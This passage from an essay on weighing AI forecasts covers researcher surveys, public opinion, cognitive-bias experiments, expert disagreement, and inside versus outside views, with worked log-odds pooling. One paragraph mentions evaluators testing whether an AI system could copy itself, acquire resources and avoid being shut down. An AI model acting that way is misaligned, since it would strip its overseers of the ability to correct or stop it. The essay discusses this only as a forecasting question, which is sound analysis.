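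The sample is too small to represent the field, and Cybernews defined AGI fairly loosely, as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. But outright dismissal was very rare among these researchers, while doubt about current methods was common. Most of the people behind the AAAI figure were not asked whether AGI will ever arrive, so the figure is poor evidence that it never will.

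### Dates that move with the wording

Researchers' dates for AGI are harder to use than they look. AI Impacts, the forecasting project that found the spreadsheet error in Armstrong and Sotala's work, has surveyed authors from leading AI conferences four times. It asked some of them when unaided machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and others when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply. Its instructions told them to think about feasibility and ignore adoption. The combined forecasts reached 50% in these years:

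| Survey | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

The figures up to 2023 come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, and the 2024 figures come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do every occupation. Yet in 2023 the researchers surveyed predicted that machines would reach the second point 69 years after the first. Grace and colleagues say they don't know why, but mention that earlier questions might have affected the answers about occupations. Respondents first gave dates for the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then thought of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking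 about such a job may well lead someone to give a later date for all occupations.

Even the form of the question affects the forecasts. Half the respondents named the year by which the chance would reach 50%, and the other half gave the chance for fixed years, such as 20 years ahead. For "every task", the first group put the 50% point 17 years away, and the second put it 34 years away. That difference is larger than the 13 years by which the combined date moved between 2022 and 2023, which newspapers reported as a dramatic change of mind. The change was probably real, because the question stayed the same and even the later of the two dates was earlier than the combined forecast of 2022. But someone could cite the 2023 survey to say that researchers expected machines to outdo us by 2047, and someone else could cite it to say that they didn't expect it this century.

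The survey samples could be biased in either direction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about their field. But Portfolio reports that the 2024 survey probably underrepresented the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts finds its respondents. About 10% of those invited answered that survey, and the results include 1,580 of them.

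Something other than technical knowledge seems to shape these dates. In every survey up to 2023, researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected machines to do every task significantly sooner than those who took it in North America. Both groups had published at the same conferences, so they presumably knew roughly the same science. Grace and colleagues say that their respondents are experts in AI research rather than in forecasting, and that nobody should treat the answers as a reliable guide to the truth.

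### The gloomier public

Ordinary people are more negative about AI than researchers are, but this doesn't necessarily mean they doubt what it can do. In 2024 the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts, whom it identified from AI conference programmes. Among the experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. The public were also more likely to expect AI to reduce the number of jobs (64%, compared with 39% of experts).

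That result is strange if the public think AI doesn't work, because a useless technology wouldn't put many people out of work. Employers might still sack people in the mistaken belief that it worked. Pew asked about effects on society, which people can expect to be bad either because AI is weak or because it is strong. Its figures show that the public like the prospect less than experts do, but they are weak evidence of what either group thinks AI will be able to do. The Forecasting Research Institute asked more directly about progress in April and May 2026, and the public expected it to be slower than the experts on its panel did.

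In a series of studies, Stephanie Tully, Chiara Longoni and Gil Appel found in 2025 that people who knew less about AI were usually more willing to use it. Students who did worse on a test of AI knowledge, for example, were more likely to use AI for their coursework. This seems to contradict the idea that people dismiss AI because they don't understand it. Tully and colleagues think this is because AI seems magical to people who don't know how it works, and they feel awe when it writes a poem. The link was weaker for tasks that don't seem to need human qualities.

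However, willingness to use AI doesn't show what people believe about its future, and the people who knew less about AI rated its capability no higher, and if anything slightly lower. So Tully and colleagues have not shown that ignorance makes people believe in AGI, just as Field has not shown that it makes people dismiss it. The result from Tully and colleagues does count against a common assumption among AI companies that people would be keener on AI if they understood it better.

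### Free models and old models

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who helped found OpenAI and later ran Tesla's AI work, offers a more specific explanation. In a post circulating by April 2026, he wrote that many people had tried the free version of ChatGPT at some point in the previous year and let it influence their opinion too much. He added that paying for the best models wouldn't convince everybody, because the largest recent gains were in programming, mathematics and research, where a computer can check the answers and customers pay well. Someone who pays $200 a month and asks for travel advice would miss most of the improvement.

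Some people do judge AI by weak products. Willison (2026), a programmer, points out that ChatGPT's voice mode ran on a much older model than the text version and gave April 2024 as its knowledge cutoff. Many people would assume that the AI they can talk to is the best one. Voice mode was also the source of popular videos in which ChatGPT answered badly when asked whether to walk or drive to the car wash.

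The available figures don't show whether this causes people to doubt AI. Axios' *The three realities of AI* presents the idea almost as fact, saying that doubters "aren't using its full capabilities". Its only data come from a March 2026 Anthropic report, which found that experienced users attempt more difficult tasks and succeed more often. That report compares users but doesn't measure what they expect of AI. It also can't separate skill from selection, because people for whom AI works well are more likely to keep using it and become experienced.

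Heavy users don't necessarily judge AI accurately either. The programmers in METR's 2025 trial used up-to-date tools in their own field, and still believed that AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down. Karpathy allows for this kind of error, since he says the people who use the best models for technical work suffer most from "AI Psychosis". His explanation of why people dismiss AI also doesn't fit Marcus or LeCun, who know what current models can do.

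Karpathy's claim would not be very hard to test. Researchers could take a few hundred doubters, give half of them the best available model and the other half a free one for a month, and ask everyone before and after how likely they think specific AI advances are by specific dates. If Karpathy is right, those given the best model should raise their forecasts more, and among them, programmers should raise theirs more than people who used it to plan holidays. Until somebody does this, his claim is a plausible guess. In a particular argument, one can ask the doubter which model they used and when.

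### Growth curves and zips

Psychologists studied one relevant habit of mind, underestimating exponential growth, long before there were chatbots. In 1975 Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria gave people the values of an invented pollution index for five consecutive years (3, 7, 20, 55 and 148) and asked them to estimate, by intuition, its value five years later. The index grows by a factor of about 2.7 a year, so it would reach about 22,000. In tasks like this, it was not unusual for two-thirds of the participants to give less than a tenth of the correct figure. Neither an explanation of exponential growth beforehand nor everyday experience with things that grow improved the estimates.

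Suppose the length of task AI can complete has just grown from half an hour to an hour in four months. Someone who expects it to keep gaining half an hour every four months will predict 5.5 hours after three years. If it keeps doubling instead, it will reach 512 hours. The person who predicted 5.5 hours could sincerely believe they had taken the trend into account.

Wagenaar and Sagaria's result is probably the best experimental reason to expect people to underestimate AI, but it can't show that any given forecast is too low. They calculated the correct answer by assuming that the growth would continue, which is what people dispute about AI. Morris (2026), in *VET*, cites their experiment against Narayanan and Kapoor. But Narayanan and Kapoor's case rests on how slowly firms and laws change, not on a curve misjudged by eye, so only evidence about firms and laws can answer it.

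In research published in 2002, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked Yale graduate students to rate, from 1 to 7, how well they understood things like zips, flush toilets and cylinder locks. The students then wrote step-by-step explanations of how some of these worked and rated their understanding again. Their ratings fell, and fell further after a question that required real understanding, such as how to pick the lock. The first study had only 16 students, but Rozenblit and Keil got similar results with other groups. People overrated their grasp of how things work much more than their knowledge of facts or stories.

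A person who says that a chatbot "just predicts the next word" may feel they understand it, as those students felt they understood a zip. If asked to write down how predicting the next word leads to a correct repair of a program the model has never seen, they would soon be stuck, and so would most AI researchers. An enthusiast who says that AGI follows from scaling would also struggle to write down the steps. Applying the experiment to AI is a guess, because it tested understanding of zips rather than language models, but it suggests an easy way to find out how much understanding is behind an opinion.

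### Pictures and stories

Other experiments show how people come to believe too much. Shortly before the 1976 American presidential election, John Carroll asked some people to imagine watching television coverage of Jimmy Carter winning, and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. Each group then thought its imagined winner was more likely to win than the other group did, even though imagining the result had taught them nothing about the election. Carroll found a similar effect when he asked people to imagine a good or a bad season for a college football team. By this reasoning, a person who has watched a dozen films about superintelligent machines should find such machines easier to believe in, even if the films contain no evidence.

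Trying to imagine an event can also make it seem less likely. In 1985 Steven Sherman and colleagues told students about an invented disease that was supposedly spreading on their campus. When the symptoms were familiar, such as headaches and aching muscles, students who imagined having the disease thought they were more likely to catch it. When the symptoms were hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver, students who tried to imagine them thought they were less likely to catch it than students who had only read the description. They took the difficulty of imagining the illness as a reason not to expect it. Someone who tries and fails to picture a machine running a laboratory could make the same mistake.

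Adding detail to a scenario can make it seem more likely. In 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman questioned 115 professional analysts at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. They asked one group how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983, and the other how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two countries would break off relations. Both events together can't be more likely than one of them alone, but the average estimate was 0.47% for both and 0.14% for the break alone. The scenario with the invasion made a better story because it gave the analysts a reason for the break.

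Stories about AI tend to have many steps. If a scenario needs five things to happen, and each has an 80% chance given the ones before it, the scenario has about a 33% chance overall. A reader who finds each step likely may think the whole scenario is nearly certain.

People who dismiss AI also tell detailed stories. One such story is that the bubble will burst, investors will flee, the laboratories will close and AI progress will stall for twenty years. Each step makes the next more believable. Someone who asks only whether AI will be able to do scientific research by 2040 is adding up the probabilities of many possible stories, including all those nobody has thought of. The total can be high even if each story is improbable.

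### Attempts to change minds

If people dismissed AI mainly because they hadn't seen the arguments, showing them the arguments should change their minds. Field tested this in the same survey. Each respondent read one of four passages, chosen at random, and rated the statements again. Three of the passages were by Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook; Leopold Aschenbrenner, who gave a vivid account of the near future; and Bill Joy, whose older piece warned about technology. The fourth, for comparison, was a magazine article about AI that didn't mention AGI or extinction.

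Concern rose slightly after the reading, but not enough to show that the passages had any effect. Only 87 people got that far, or about 22 for each passage. With groups that small, a comparison between two passages would often miss a difference of less than about one point on the five-point scale. A five-minute reading is also a weak test of whether people would change their minds after studying a subject.

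The respondents' comments are more informative. Several objected to the reasoning rather than the conclusion. One complained that the writer had extrapolated "naively from a graph" and said that by the same logic Moore's law, the steady shrinking of computer parts, would eventually produce transistors smaller than physics allows. This is a fair argument against anyone who thinks a trend has no limit, though it doesn't establish where the limit is for AI. The respondents found Russell's passage the most convincing. In interviews in 2022, Vael Gates had likewise found that machine-learning researchers preferred technical material written by people in their own field.

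For a study published in 2024, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters, to work through their disagreement in spring 2023. The worried group put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe (roughly, human extinction or something close to it) by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Participants spent between 25 and 100 hours on the project, reading each other's arguments and looking for questions whose answers would change their minds.

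Neither group moved much towards the other. They could summarise each other's arguments well, so their disagreement is hard to attribute to ignorance or inattention. One of the best questions they found for narrowing it was whether, by 2030, evaluators such as METR would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The organisers calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap of 20 percentage points by about one point.

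The two groups were much closer when the question covered the next thousand years and a wider range of disasters, such as a large fall in population or well-being. The sceptics then gave a median of 30% and the worried group 40%. Much of the disagreement was therefore about speed. Arguing that changes on this scale are possible won't sway someone who thinks they take centuries.

The study was about catastrophe rather than capability, and its sample of 22 people is too small to show how common such stubbornness is. But the sceptics in it had the matter explained to them for weeks by people who knew the subject, which is hard to reconcile with the view that sceptics only need an explanation.

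### The charge of denial

Some writers now treat the dismissal of AI as a psychological symptom. In a late 2025 VentureBeat article, the engineer Louis Rosenberg says that society has fallen into "AI denial", and notes that denial is the first stage of grief. He sees talk of a bubble and of "AI slop" as a defence mechanism against the prospect that humans will soon cease to be the most intelligent beings on the planet.

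His evidence is that AI has improved much faster than most computer scientists predicted, that 20% of organisations already get tangible value from it and that 85% increased their spending on it in 2025. The improvement is relevant to capability, but the spending shows only what organisations expect, as he more or less admits when he says that expectation drives the investment. None of this is evidence about grief. If fear of being overtaken made people deny what AI can do, the most frightened people would probably have the lowest opinion of it. Pew found that most Americans expect AI to destroy jobs, so they seem more likely to fear it because they think it works.

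In *The Peculiar Persistence of the AI Denialists*, the political scientist Yascha Mounk divides journalists who dismiss AI into three groups. Some say that AI is incompetent, others that it is merely a stochastic parrot, and others that it will have little effect on the economy. His example of the first group, Jia Tolentino, is an easy target because she attacked AI in The New Yorker and admitted that she had never used ChatGPT. He is also right that calling a model a parrot doesn't change what it can do.

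But the economists in Mounk's third group are making a claim about adoption, which they can hold without denying anything about what AI can do. They may be right for a long time because, as Mounk explains, regulation and the interests of doctors have kept AI from changing medicine much. He also overstates what AI can do, for instance when he writes that it rivals "all but the most gifted humans" in most fields. In 2025, when he made that claim, the best agents still failed at most research tasks that took a person a few hours.

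Morris, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, has a more careful scheme. She sorts opinions about AI by whether they are favourable or hostile (valence), how well they think AI works (effectiveness) and how fast they expect it to develop and spread (trajectory). This gives four common positions:

| Position | Attitude | How well AI works | How fast it moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hype | Favourable | Very well | Fast |
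| Doom | Hostile | Very well | Fast |
| Denial | Hostile | Badly | Slowly |
| Normalcy | Neutral to favourable | Moderately | Slowly |

The table shows that supporters of Hype and Doom agree about capability, which people tend to overlook because the two groups often quarrel. Morris puts Narayanan and Kapoor under Normalcy, and puts Marcus, Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna under Denial.

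It is less clear that those three belong together. Morris defines Denial as the view that AI is not and can never be intelligent in the way people are. But she says that Marcus rejects only the current approach and would like researchers to combine neural networks with explicit rules and logic. He therefore claims that present methods will not succeed, which most of the AAAI's respondents also thought probable, but he does not deny that machines could be intelligent. Calling his view "denial" without qualification makes it sound like the much stronger claim that they never could be.

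AI can both work badly and do great harm, although Morris also finds a tension in the Denial position because its supporters make both claims. A system that wrongly cuts off people's benefits, for example, does harm because it works badly. The tension appears only when a critic says both that AI can't do a job and that it will do the job well enough to make the workers unnecessary.

Her strongest reply to Denial is what AI can already do. She cites its discoveries in mathematics, the security flaws it has found that experts had missed, and its score of 87.6% on a programming test. These results refute the claim that AI is useless. They are weaker evidence against the claim that it will never run a research project, since someone who believes that may accept all of them.

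Bender (2026), in *Resistance Isn't Denialism*, rejects the label. She was replying to another version of Rosenberg's article and to Ethan Mollick, a business-school professor who had said that critics should try as hard as they can to make AI work and report where it fails. Bender answers that it isn't her job to test products for technology companies. She says that she and her allies reject the companies' premises, including that "AI" is one thing and that it is inevitable, and that they are neither afraid nor under-informed. She would rather talk about data centres, workers' rights and the theft of artists' work.

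Opposing AI makes sense as a position on what society should do. Somebody can oppose a motorway without denying that cars work. Axios puts people who understand AI and want no part of it in a separate camp, which it calls resisters. Under Truzzi's rule, a resister who makes no claim about AI's capability doesn't have to provide evidence about it.

If Bender only declines to discuss what AI will be able to do, nobody can cite her as an authority for the view that it won't do much. But in their book *The AI Con*, she and Hanna also say that the systems can't do what their makers promise. That is a claim about capability, so it needs evidence, including the kind of test that Mollick asked for, though Bender needn't run the tests herself.

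Each camp also questions the other's motives. Rosenberg says his opponents are protecting themselves from bad news, and Bender points out that Rosenberg runs an AI company. Either may be right, but, as with Turing's "heads in the sand" objection, a bad motive doesn't make a belief false. A motive is a good reason to check a person's evidence and give little weight to their unsupported claims, and this applies to companies that sell AI at least as much as to people who dislike it.

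Companies can have financial reasons to play down AI as well as to promote it. In 2018 Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks, warned that companies might one day spread doubt about superintelligence to avoid regulation, as tobacco companies did about the harm from smoking. He thought that most scepticism at the time was honest, but that such a campaign would probably work because the subject is so uncertain and there are many sincere sceptics to quote. So far the heads of the large AI companies have mostly done the reverse. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic have written essays about how powerful AI will soon be, and both signed a 2023 statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to the risks from pandemics and nuclear war. They may be sincere, and such claims also help to raise money. A company could easily tell investors that AGI is close while telling legislators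 that it is too far off to regulate, but anyone who suspects this can compare what it tells each group.

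## How to weigh technical knowledge against outside judgement

Engineers who train language models know things about them that outsiders can't easily learn, and some of these engineers expect AGI within a few years. Outsiders have often watched other technologies arrive late or not at all. How much someone with neither background should trust each group depends on the claim.

### Kinds of knowledge

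People who build models know how training works, which methods have failed, and sometimes what an unreleased model can do. People who measure models know how a score can mislead, for instance because a test contains puzzles with no solution. Good forecasters know how often similar projects finish on time, and have practice at expressing their uncertainty as probabilities. People who work where AI would be used, such as radiologists, know what the job involves.

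| Claim | Whose knowledge bears on it most |
|---|---|
| The next model will predict text better by a stated amount | Builders |
| Today's best model can repair most faults in a large program | Measurers, and programmers who know which faults matter |
| A model will run a three-month research project alone by 2030 | Builders and forecasters, with scientists to say what such a project involves |
| Hospitals will need fewer radiologists by 2035 | Radiologists, hospital managers and people who study how technologies spread |

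Expertise in one area doesn't guarantee good judgement in another. Hinton understood neural networks when he told hospitals to stop training radiologists, but he misjudged the job. The programmers in METR's 2025 trial knew their own projects very well, but they thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

For long-range questions, technical knowledge may matter less than people assume. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) accept that the public has good reason to defer to specialists on whether computing resources will run short or scaling will plateau. But they argue that the dispute over whether AGI will transform society is mostly about history. People disagree about whether intelligence needs a biological body, how far ahead anyone can sensibly forecast, and whether technology as a whole keeps accelerating, and knowing how to train a network does not settle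 these questions. Hinton himself attributed the difference between optimists and pessimists to temperament, and said he worried partly because he was "mildly depressed".

Fisher and Severini want to broaden who counts as an expert. That seems right for claims about 2100 but much less so for claims about next year. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, AI specialists gave higher probabilities than generalists did to all four test results that models later achieved. An insider's advantage probably shrinks as the date gets more distant, because more depends on discoveries nobody has made yet and on decisions by people outside the laboratories.

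### Experts outside their field

Linus Pauling won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and for peace, then told the public that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer. In *Epistemic Trespassing*, the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne (2018) uses him as an example of an expert who passes judgement in a field where he lacks the evidence or the skills. Ballantyne thinks this happens most with "hybridized questions", which need evidence or skills from several fields. One of his examples is what caused the extinction that killed the dinosaurs, which geologists, climatologists and others all study. The question of when AI will do most intellectual work is also hybridized. It involves machine learning, chip manufacture, economics and the details of a great many jobs, so practically everyone who answers it is trespassing in at least one of these fields.

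Ballantyne considers three defences a trespasser might offer:

- *The other field has nothing relevant to say.* This is a fair reason to ignore astrologers. But a critic who says it about machine learning, or an engineer who says it about economics, has to know the field well enough to tell that it is worthless.
- *My own evidence settles the matter.* J. R. Lucas thought Gödel's theorem did this for minds and machines. Anyone who claims to have such evidence should be able to explain why informed people are still arguing.
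- *My skills carry over.* A physicist may feel that years of careful reasoning qualify her to judge AI.

Experiments give limited support to the last defence. In one, boys who had learned how water bends light adjusted better than other boys when researchers changed the depth of an underwater target, but this was a small change of task. In another, people who had solved a puzzle about medicine failed to solve the same puzzle when it was about warfare. Skills can also carry over when they shouldn't. Researchers told schoolchildren that a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats, and asked how old the captain was. About three-quarters gave a number, and one explained that he "only had to add". An economist who fits AI to the history of electricity, or an engineer who extends a curve of test scores to the whole economy, may also be applying a familiar method where it doesn't fit.

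Ballantyne advises trespassers, experts who pass judgement outside their own field, to learn the other field or to be confident only about questions inside their own. They can also make conditional claims. A radiologist who makes no forecast about whether AI will read scans perfectly can say with some authority that if it does, hospitals will still need somebody to carry out biopsies. Ballantyne suspects that most important questions require trespassing, and suggests doing it with people from the other field.

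Ballantyne's critics think he is too hard on trespassers. In *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, the economist Noah Smith asks who decides which group owns a subject, and complains that Ballantyne ignores the good that outsiders can do. Driverless cars are an example in Smith's favour, since a policy institute, not a car company, calculated how much testing they would need. Levy and Varley argue in *Mind the guardrails* that trespassers often do have the skills and evidence they need, but must also know when to defer, and to whom. Satta (2022), in *Epistemic Trespassing and Expert Witness Testimony*, reports a simpler safeguard from the philosopher Mikkel Gerken. Experts who speak outside their field, to people likely to take them for experts, should qualify what they say, which Hinton could have done in one sentence.

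### Choosing between experts

In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asks how a novice can choose between two experts who disagree without first becoming an expert. He proposes looking at five things: the experts' arguments, how many other experts agree with them, their credentials, their interests and their track records.

A novice usually can't check an expert's premises but can follow how experts answer each other's objections. If one expert answers every objection and the other doesn't, the first probably knows more. Fluency is a poor guide, since practised debaters can sound well informed about anything. In the dispute over Apple's puzzle experiment, a reader who had never trained a network could see that the researchers conceded one objection and that another didn't explain the failures on smaller puzzles. That reader could conclude that both sides had a case.

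Counting experts is riskier. Suppose an expert is three times as likely to predict AGI by 2040 if it is coming as if it isn't. Someone who starts at 50% should move to 75% on hearing her. A second expert, just as reliable, who reached the same view independently should move them to 90%. If the second expert merely repeats the first, they should stay at 75%. Goldman shows that a supporter $Y$ adds to the evidence from $X$ for a hypothesis $H$ only if

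$$P(Y \text{ agrees} \mid X \text{ believes } H,\ H \text{ true}) > P(Y \text{ agrees} \mid X \text{ believes } H,\ H \text{ false})$$

Someone who adopts another person's view 40% of the time, regardless of whether it is right, adds no evidence by agreeing. Few AI researchers are that uncritical, but they read the same papers and move between the same few companies. Hundreds of signatures on a statement about AI are therefore much weaker evidence than hundreds of separate judgements. The same is true of hundreds of critics who learned the phrase "stochastic parrot" from one paper.

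Credentials hardly help here, because both sides have them. Hinton and LeCun shared a Turing Award and disagree about where language models are heading. A prize or a degree shows that other experts think the holder has mastered the field's methods, which in AI are for building networks, not for predicting when inventions will arrive. Mizrahi goes further in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, citing evidence that experts' judgements under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true than novices'. That claim is too sweeping for AI, since educated members of the public did far worse than the experts in the 2022 tournament.

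### What a financial interest does to testimony

Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs. Of the reports funded by non-profit organisations, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. The companies need not have falsified anything, because they may have funded studies only of drugs that already looked promising. But a reader learns less from a favourable report funded by a company than from one funded by a non-profit.

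The same reasoning applies to promises about AI. Suppose the head of a company that needs investors has a 90% chance of predicting AGI within five years if it is coming by then, and an 80% chance if it isn't. His prediction should move a listener from 50% to only 53%. If a researcher with nothing to gain has a 60% chance of making the same prediction if it is true and a 20% chance if it is false, hers should move the listener to 75%. These figures are invented, but they show why an interested party's statement can be sincere, and even true, but provide almost no evidence.

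Statements against the speaker's interest deserve more weight. OpenAI's report that its agents failed at most of its longer research tasks is easier to believe than its forecasts. It can be hard to tell which statements serve the speaker's interest, though. The investor Marc Andreessen says that some company heads warn about AI because regulation would keep out their competitors. Critics have interests too, in books, newsletters and rival research programmes, though usually with much less money involved.

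Goldman thinks novices will find it harder to detect a bias that affects a whole field. For example, researchers across a field may all exaggerate their evidence to win funds. Most of the people who know frontier models best work for a handful of companies, so there are few disinterested insiders to compare them with. This makes outside evaluators such as METR valuable, even though they depend on the companies for access.

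### Track records

Goldman suggests that an expert's past success may be a novice's best evidence. A novice who couldn't judge an answer when it was given can often check it later, so relying on past success is less circular than it looks. Few people can work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there that day will be able to see whether it happens. Predictions about AI also become easy to check. LeCun's claim about objects on moving tables took some expertise to assess in January 2022, but a year later anybody could test it by asking a chatbot.

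Goldman notes that a juror can't research an expert witness's record. People following the AI debate can, because most predictions are online, but they need to look at all of a forecaster's predictions, not just the ones she quotes. Even full records mostly cover test scores a year or two ahead, and accuracy on those is weak evidence of who is right about AGI.

*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* doubts that novices can reliably reach better-justified judgements when experts disagree. That may be true if the novice has to choose which expert to believe, but on AI a novice can settle on a probability between the experts' figures.

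### Inside and outside views

Many disputes between insiders and outsiders arise from two ways of forecasting, which Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo described in their 1993 paper *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*. Kahneman had been on a team in Israel that was writing a school curriculum on decision-making. The members estimated that they needed another 18 to 30 months. Then someone asked the team's curriculum specialist how similar teams had fared. He said that about 40% had never finished, and that he couldn't think of one that had finished in under seven years. Kahneman's team took eight years to finish.

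An estimate based on the team's own plan is an inside view, while one based on the record of similar teams is an outside view. The specialist knew that record but hadn't thought to use it until somebody asked.

Experiments with students found the same thing. One group expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it. Researchers also asked when they had finished similar work in the past, and they said one day before the deadline. A forecast based only on that answer would have been more accurate than the students' plans.

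People who doubt AGI often say they are judging insiders' plans by how such plans usually turn out. But writing a school curriculum belongs to an obvious group of similar projects, whereas AGI could belong to several groups.

### Which past cases count

The economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, argued about this for years. In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, Yudkowsky (2005) said that an outside view, which relies on similar past cases, couldn't predict when AI would arrive because no past situation was similar enough. He added that people tend to choose an analogy after deciding what they want it to prove. Hanson replied that the research on outside views didn't require such close similarity.

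Hanson's own outside view treats history as a few long periods of steady growth, each much faster than the one before. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* he suggested that machines with human-level intelligence could start the next. These are his figures, with the number of doublings worked out from them:

| Period | Start | Time to double | Doublings before the next period |
|---|---|---|---|
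| Animal brains | 550 million BC | 34 million years (brain size) | 16 |
| Human hunters | 2 million BC | 230,000 years (population) | 9 |
| Farming | 4700 BC | 860 years | 7.5 |
| Industry | 1730 | 58 years at first, about 15 now | Not yet known |

Take the forecast that by 2050 AI will have sped up the world economy as much as farming or industry did. The three finished periods lasted about 11 doublings on average. If each doubling has a 1 in 11 chance of being the last, and the economy doubles every 15 years, then the 24 years from 2026 hold 1.6 doublings and the chance of a new period is about 14%. (This assumes that AI would be the cause.)

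A commenter called taw grouped forecasts of advanced AI with beliefs in the coming of a new world, good or evil, and said that such beliefs had always been wrong. Suppose somebody collects 50 of these beliefs and finds that all 50 failed. A common rule for estimating the chance of something that has never happened adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, which gives the next such belief a 1 in 52 chance of being right, or about 2%.

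The same forecast has a 14% chance under one comparison and a 2% chance under the other. Both calculations look objective, but the difference comes entirely from what the forecaster decided to count. The second figure depends especially on how somebody compiled the list, which may omit a person who correctly expected in 1800 that steam engines would transform the world.

Yudkowsky called this "reference class tennis" in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*. His own comparison was with the origin of life and the beginning of human design, which would suggest that people who expect things to go on roughly as before will look absurdly cautious. He pointed out that whatever happens, someone will be able to say afterwards that it was obviously like one of these cases and unlike the others. He thought an outside view should end an argument only when the new case resembles the past cases as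 closely as they resemble each other, as with many essays by one student.

Hanson objected that he had never tried to end the argument. He argued that the inside and outside views lie on a continuum, and that forecasters should ask how well tested their concepts are. Yudkowsky's forecasts relied on "intelligence" and "self-improvement", and Hanson wanted to see the record of people who had used those concepts to predict anything. This is a good reply, because someone who rejects every comparison has only a theory left, and theories about unbuilt machines have a poor record too.

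The comparison problem is much less serious for narrow questions. AI companies have made many dated promises, so forecasters can work out how late they usually run. They can also measure how long new benchmarks last before models master them. There is no such record for AGI. Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, collects comparison classes for the risk of an AI catastrophe but admits that superhuman AGI is "in a real sense unprecedented". Forecasters can reasonably start from several such classes, provided they report how much the resulting estimates differ.

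Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the *AI 2027* group, describes another problem in *Taboo "Outside View"*, published by the Center on Long-Term Risk. People were using "outside view" to mean extending a trend, deferring to a survey, correcting for other people's enthusiasm, or feeling that AGI sounds like science fiction. He guessed that only about a fifth of uses involved comparison with a class of past cases. All these methods can be useful, but the evidence from curricula and essays supports only the comparison with past cases. When somebody says that AGI is unlikely "on the outside view", it is worth asking which past cases they are using.

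### Combining two forecasts

Suppose an insider puts the chance of some AI capability by 2030 at 60%, and an outsider puts it at 10%. One way to combine them is to average their log odds. The odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so the insider's are 1.5 and the outsider's are about 0.11. If $w$ is the weight on the insider, the combined probability $p$ satisfies

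$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = w\,\ln\frac{0.6}{0.4} + (1-w)\,\ln\frac{0.1}{0.9}$$

The two logarithms are 0.405 and −2.197. With equal weights the right-hand side is −0.896, which gives 29%. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3 it is −0.375, which gives 41%. Averaging the percentages directly would give 35% and 45%.

On a log-odds scale, the step from 1% to 0.1% is about as large as the step from 10% to 1%, so extreme forecasts have a lot of influence. If the outsider had said 0.1%, the equally weighted answer would be about 4%. A forecaster should earn that influence by showing that events she calls one-in-a-thousand are that rare.

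Some groups then push the combined figure further from 50%. For example, multiplying the log odds by 1.5 would turn 29% into 21%. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, the team that won a large forecasting tournament made this kind of adjustment to its volunteers' predictions. It makes sense when people lean the same way for different reasons, because together they have more evidence than any one of them. There is little reason to do it here, because the two people lean in opposite directions.

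Adding more insiders changes less than one might expect. If $n$ experts are equally accurate and each pair's errors have a correlation of $\rho$, their average is as good as the average of

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent experts. For three experts whose errors correlate at 0.8, this is 3 divided by 2.6, or about 1.15. A thousand such experts count as 1.25. The reason is that averaging cancels the mistakes people make separately but not the ones they share. If ten insiders all assume that a trend will continue, and it stops, they are all wrong together.

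### Where the weights come from

The weights should come from past forecasts on similar questions. A forecaster could find the weight that would have scored best on one set of questions, then check it on another. This takes many questions, as the 2022 tournament shows. The best weight for the experts would be 100% on its four AI results and zero on green technology, where the superforecasters' estimates were closer to the outcomes, and neither weight would be a sensible guide to a new question.

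Without a suitable record, people guess how much weight to give the insider, and the guess can change the forecast a lot. In the example, raising the insider's weight from 0.1 to 0.9 raises the combined forecast from 13% to 54%. Someone who already expects the capability will tend to find the insider impressive and so give them more weight. Kokotajlo warns against mixing inside and outside views with weights chosen by intuition, which people sometimes do because they believe forecasting research recommends it.

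Averaging with guessed weights can also count the same evidence twice. If the insider has already come down from 80% to 60% because projects usually run late, averaging with an outsider who makes the same point applies that correction again. The two may also define the capability differently, which would make their average meaningless. When there is no record, it is more honest to use equal weights and state the range, here 10% to 60%, than to present 41% as a finding.

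### Questions for a dismissal or a promise

The same questions apply to somebody who says AI will never do something and to somebody who says it will do it by 2028:

1. Which claim is it? Does it concern today's systems, the present approach, all machines, or how widely people will use AI?
2. How probable does the speaker think it is, and by when?
3. What mechanism would bring it about or prevent it?
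4. How recent is the evidence, and which systems does it describe?
5. What would change the speaker's mind?

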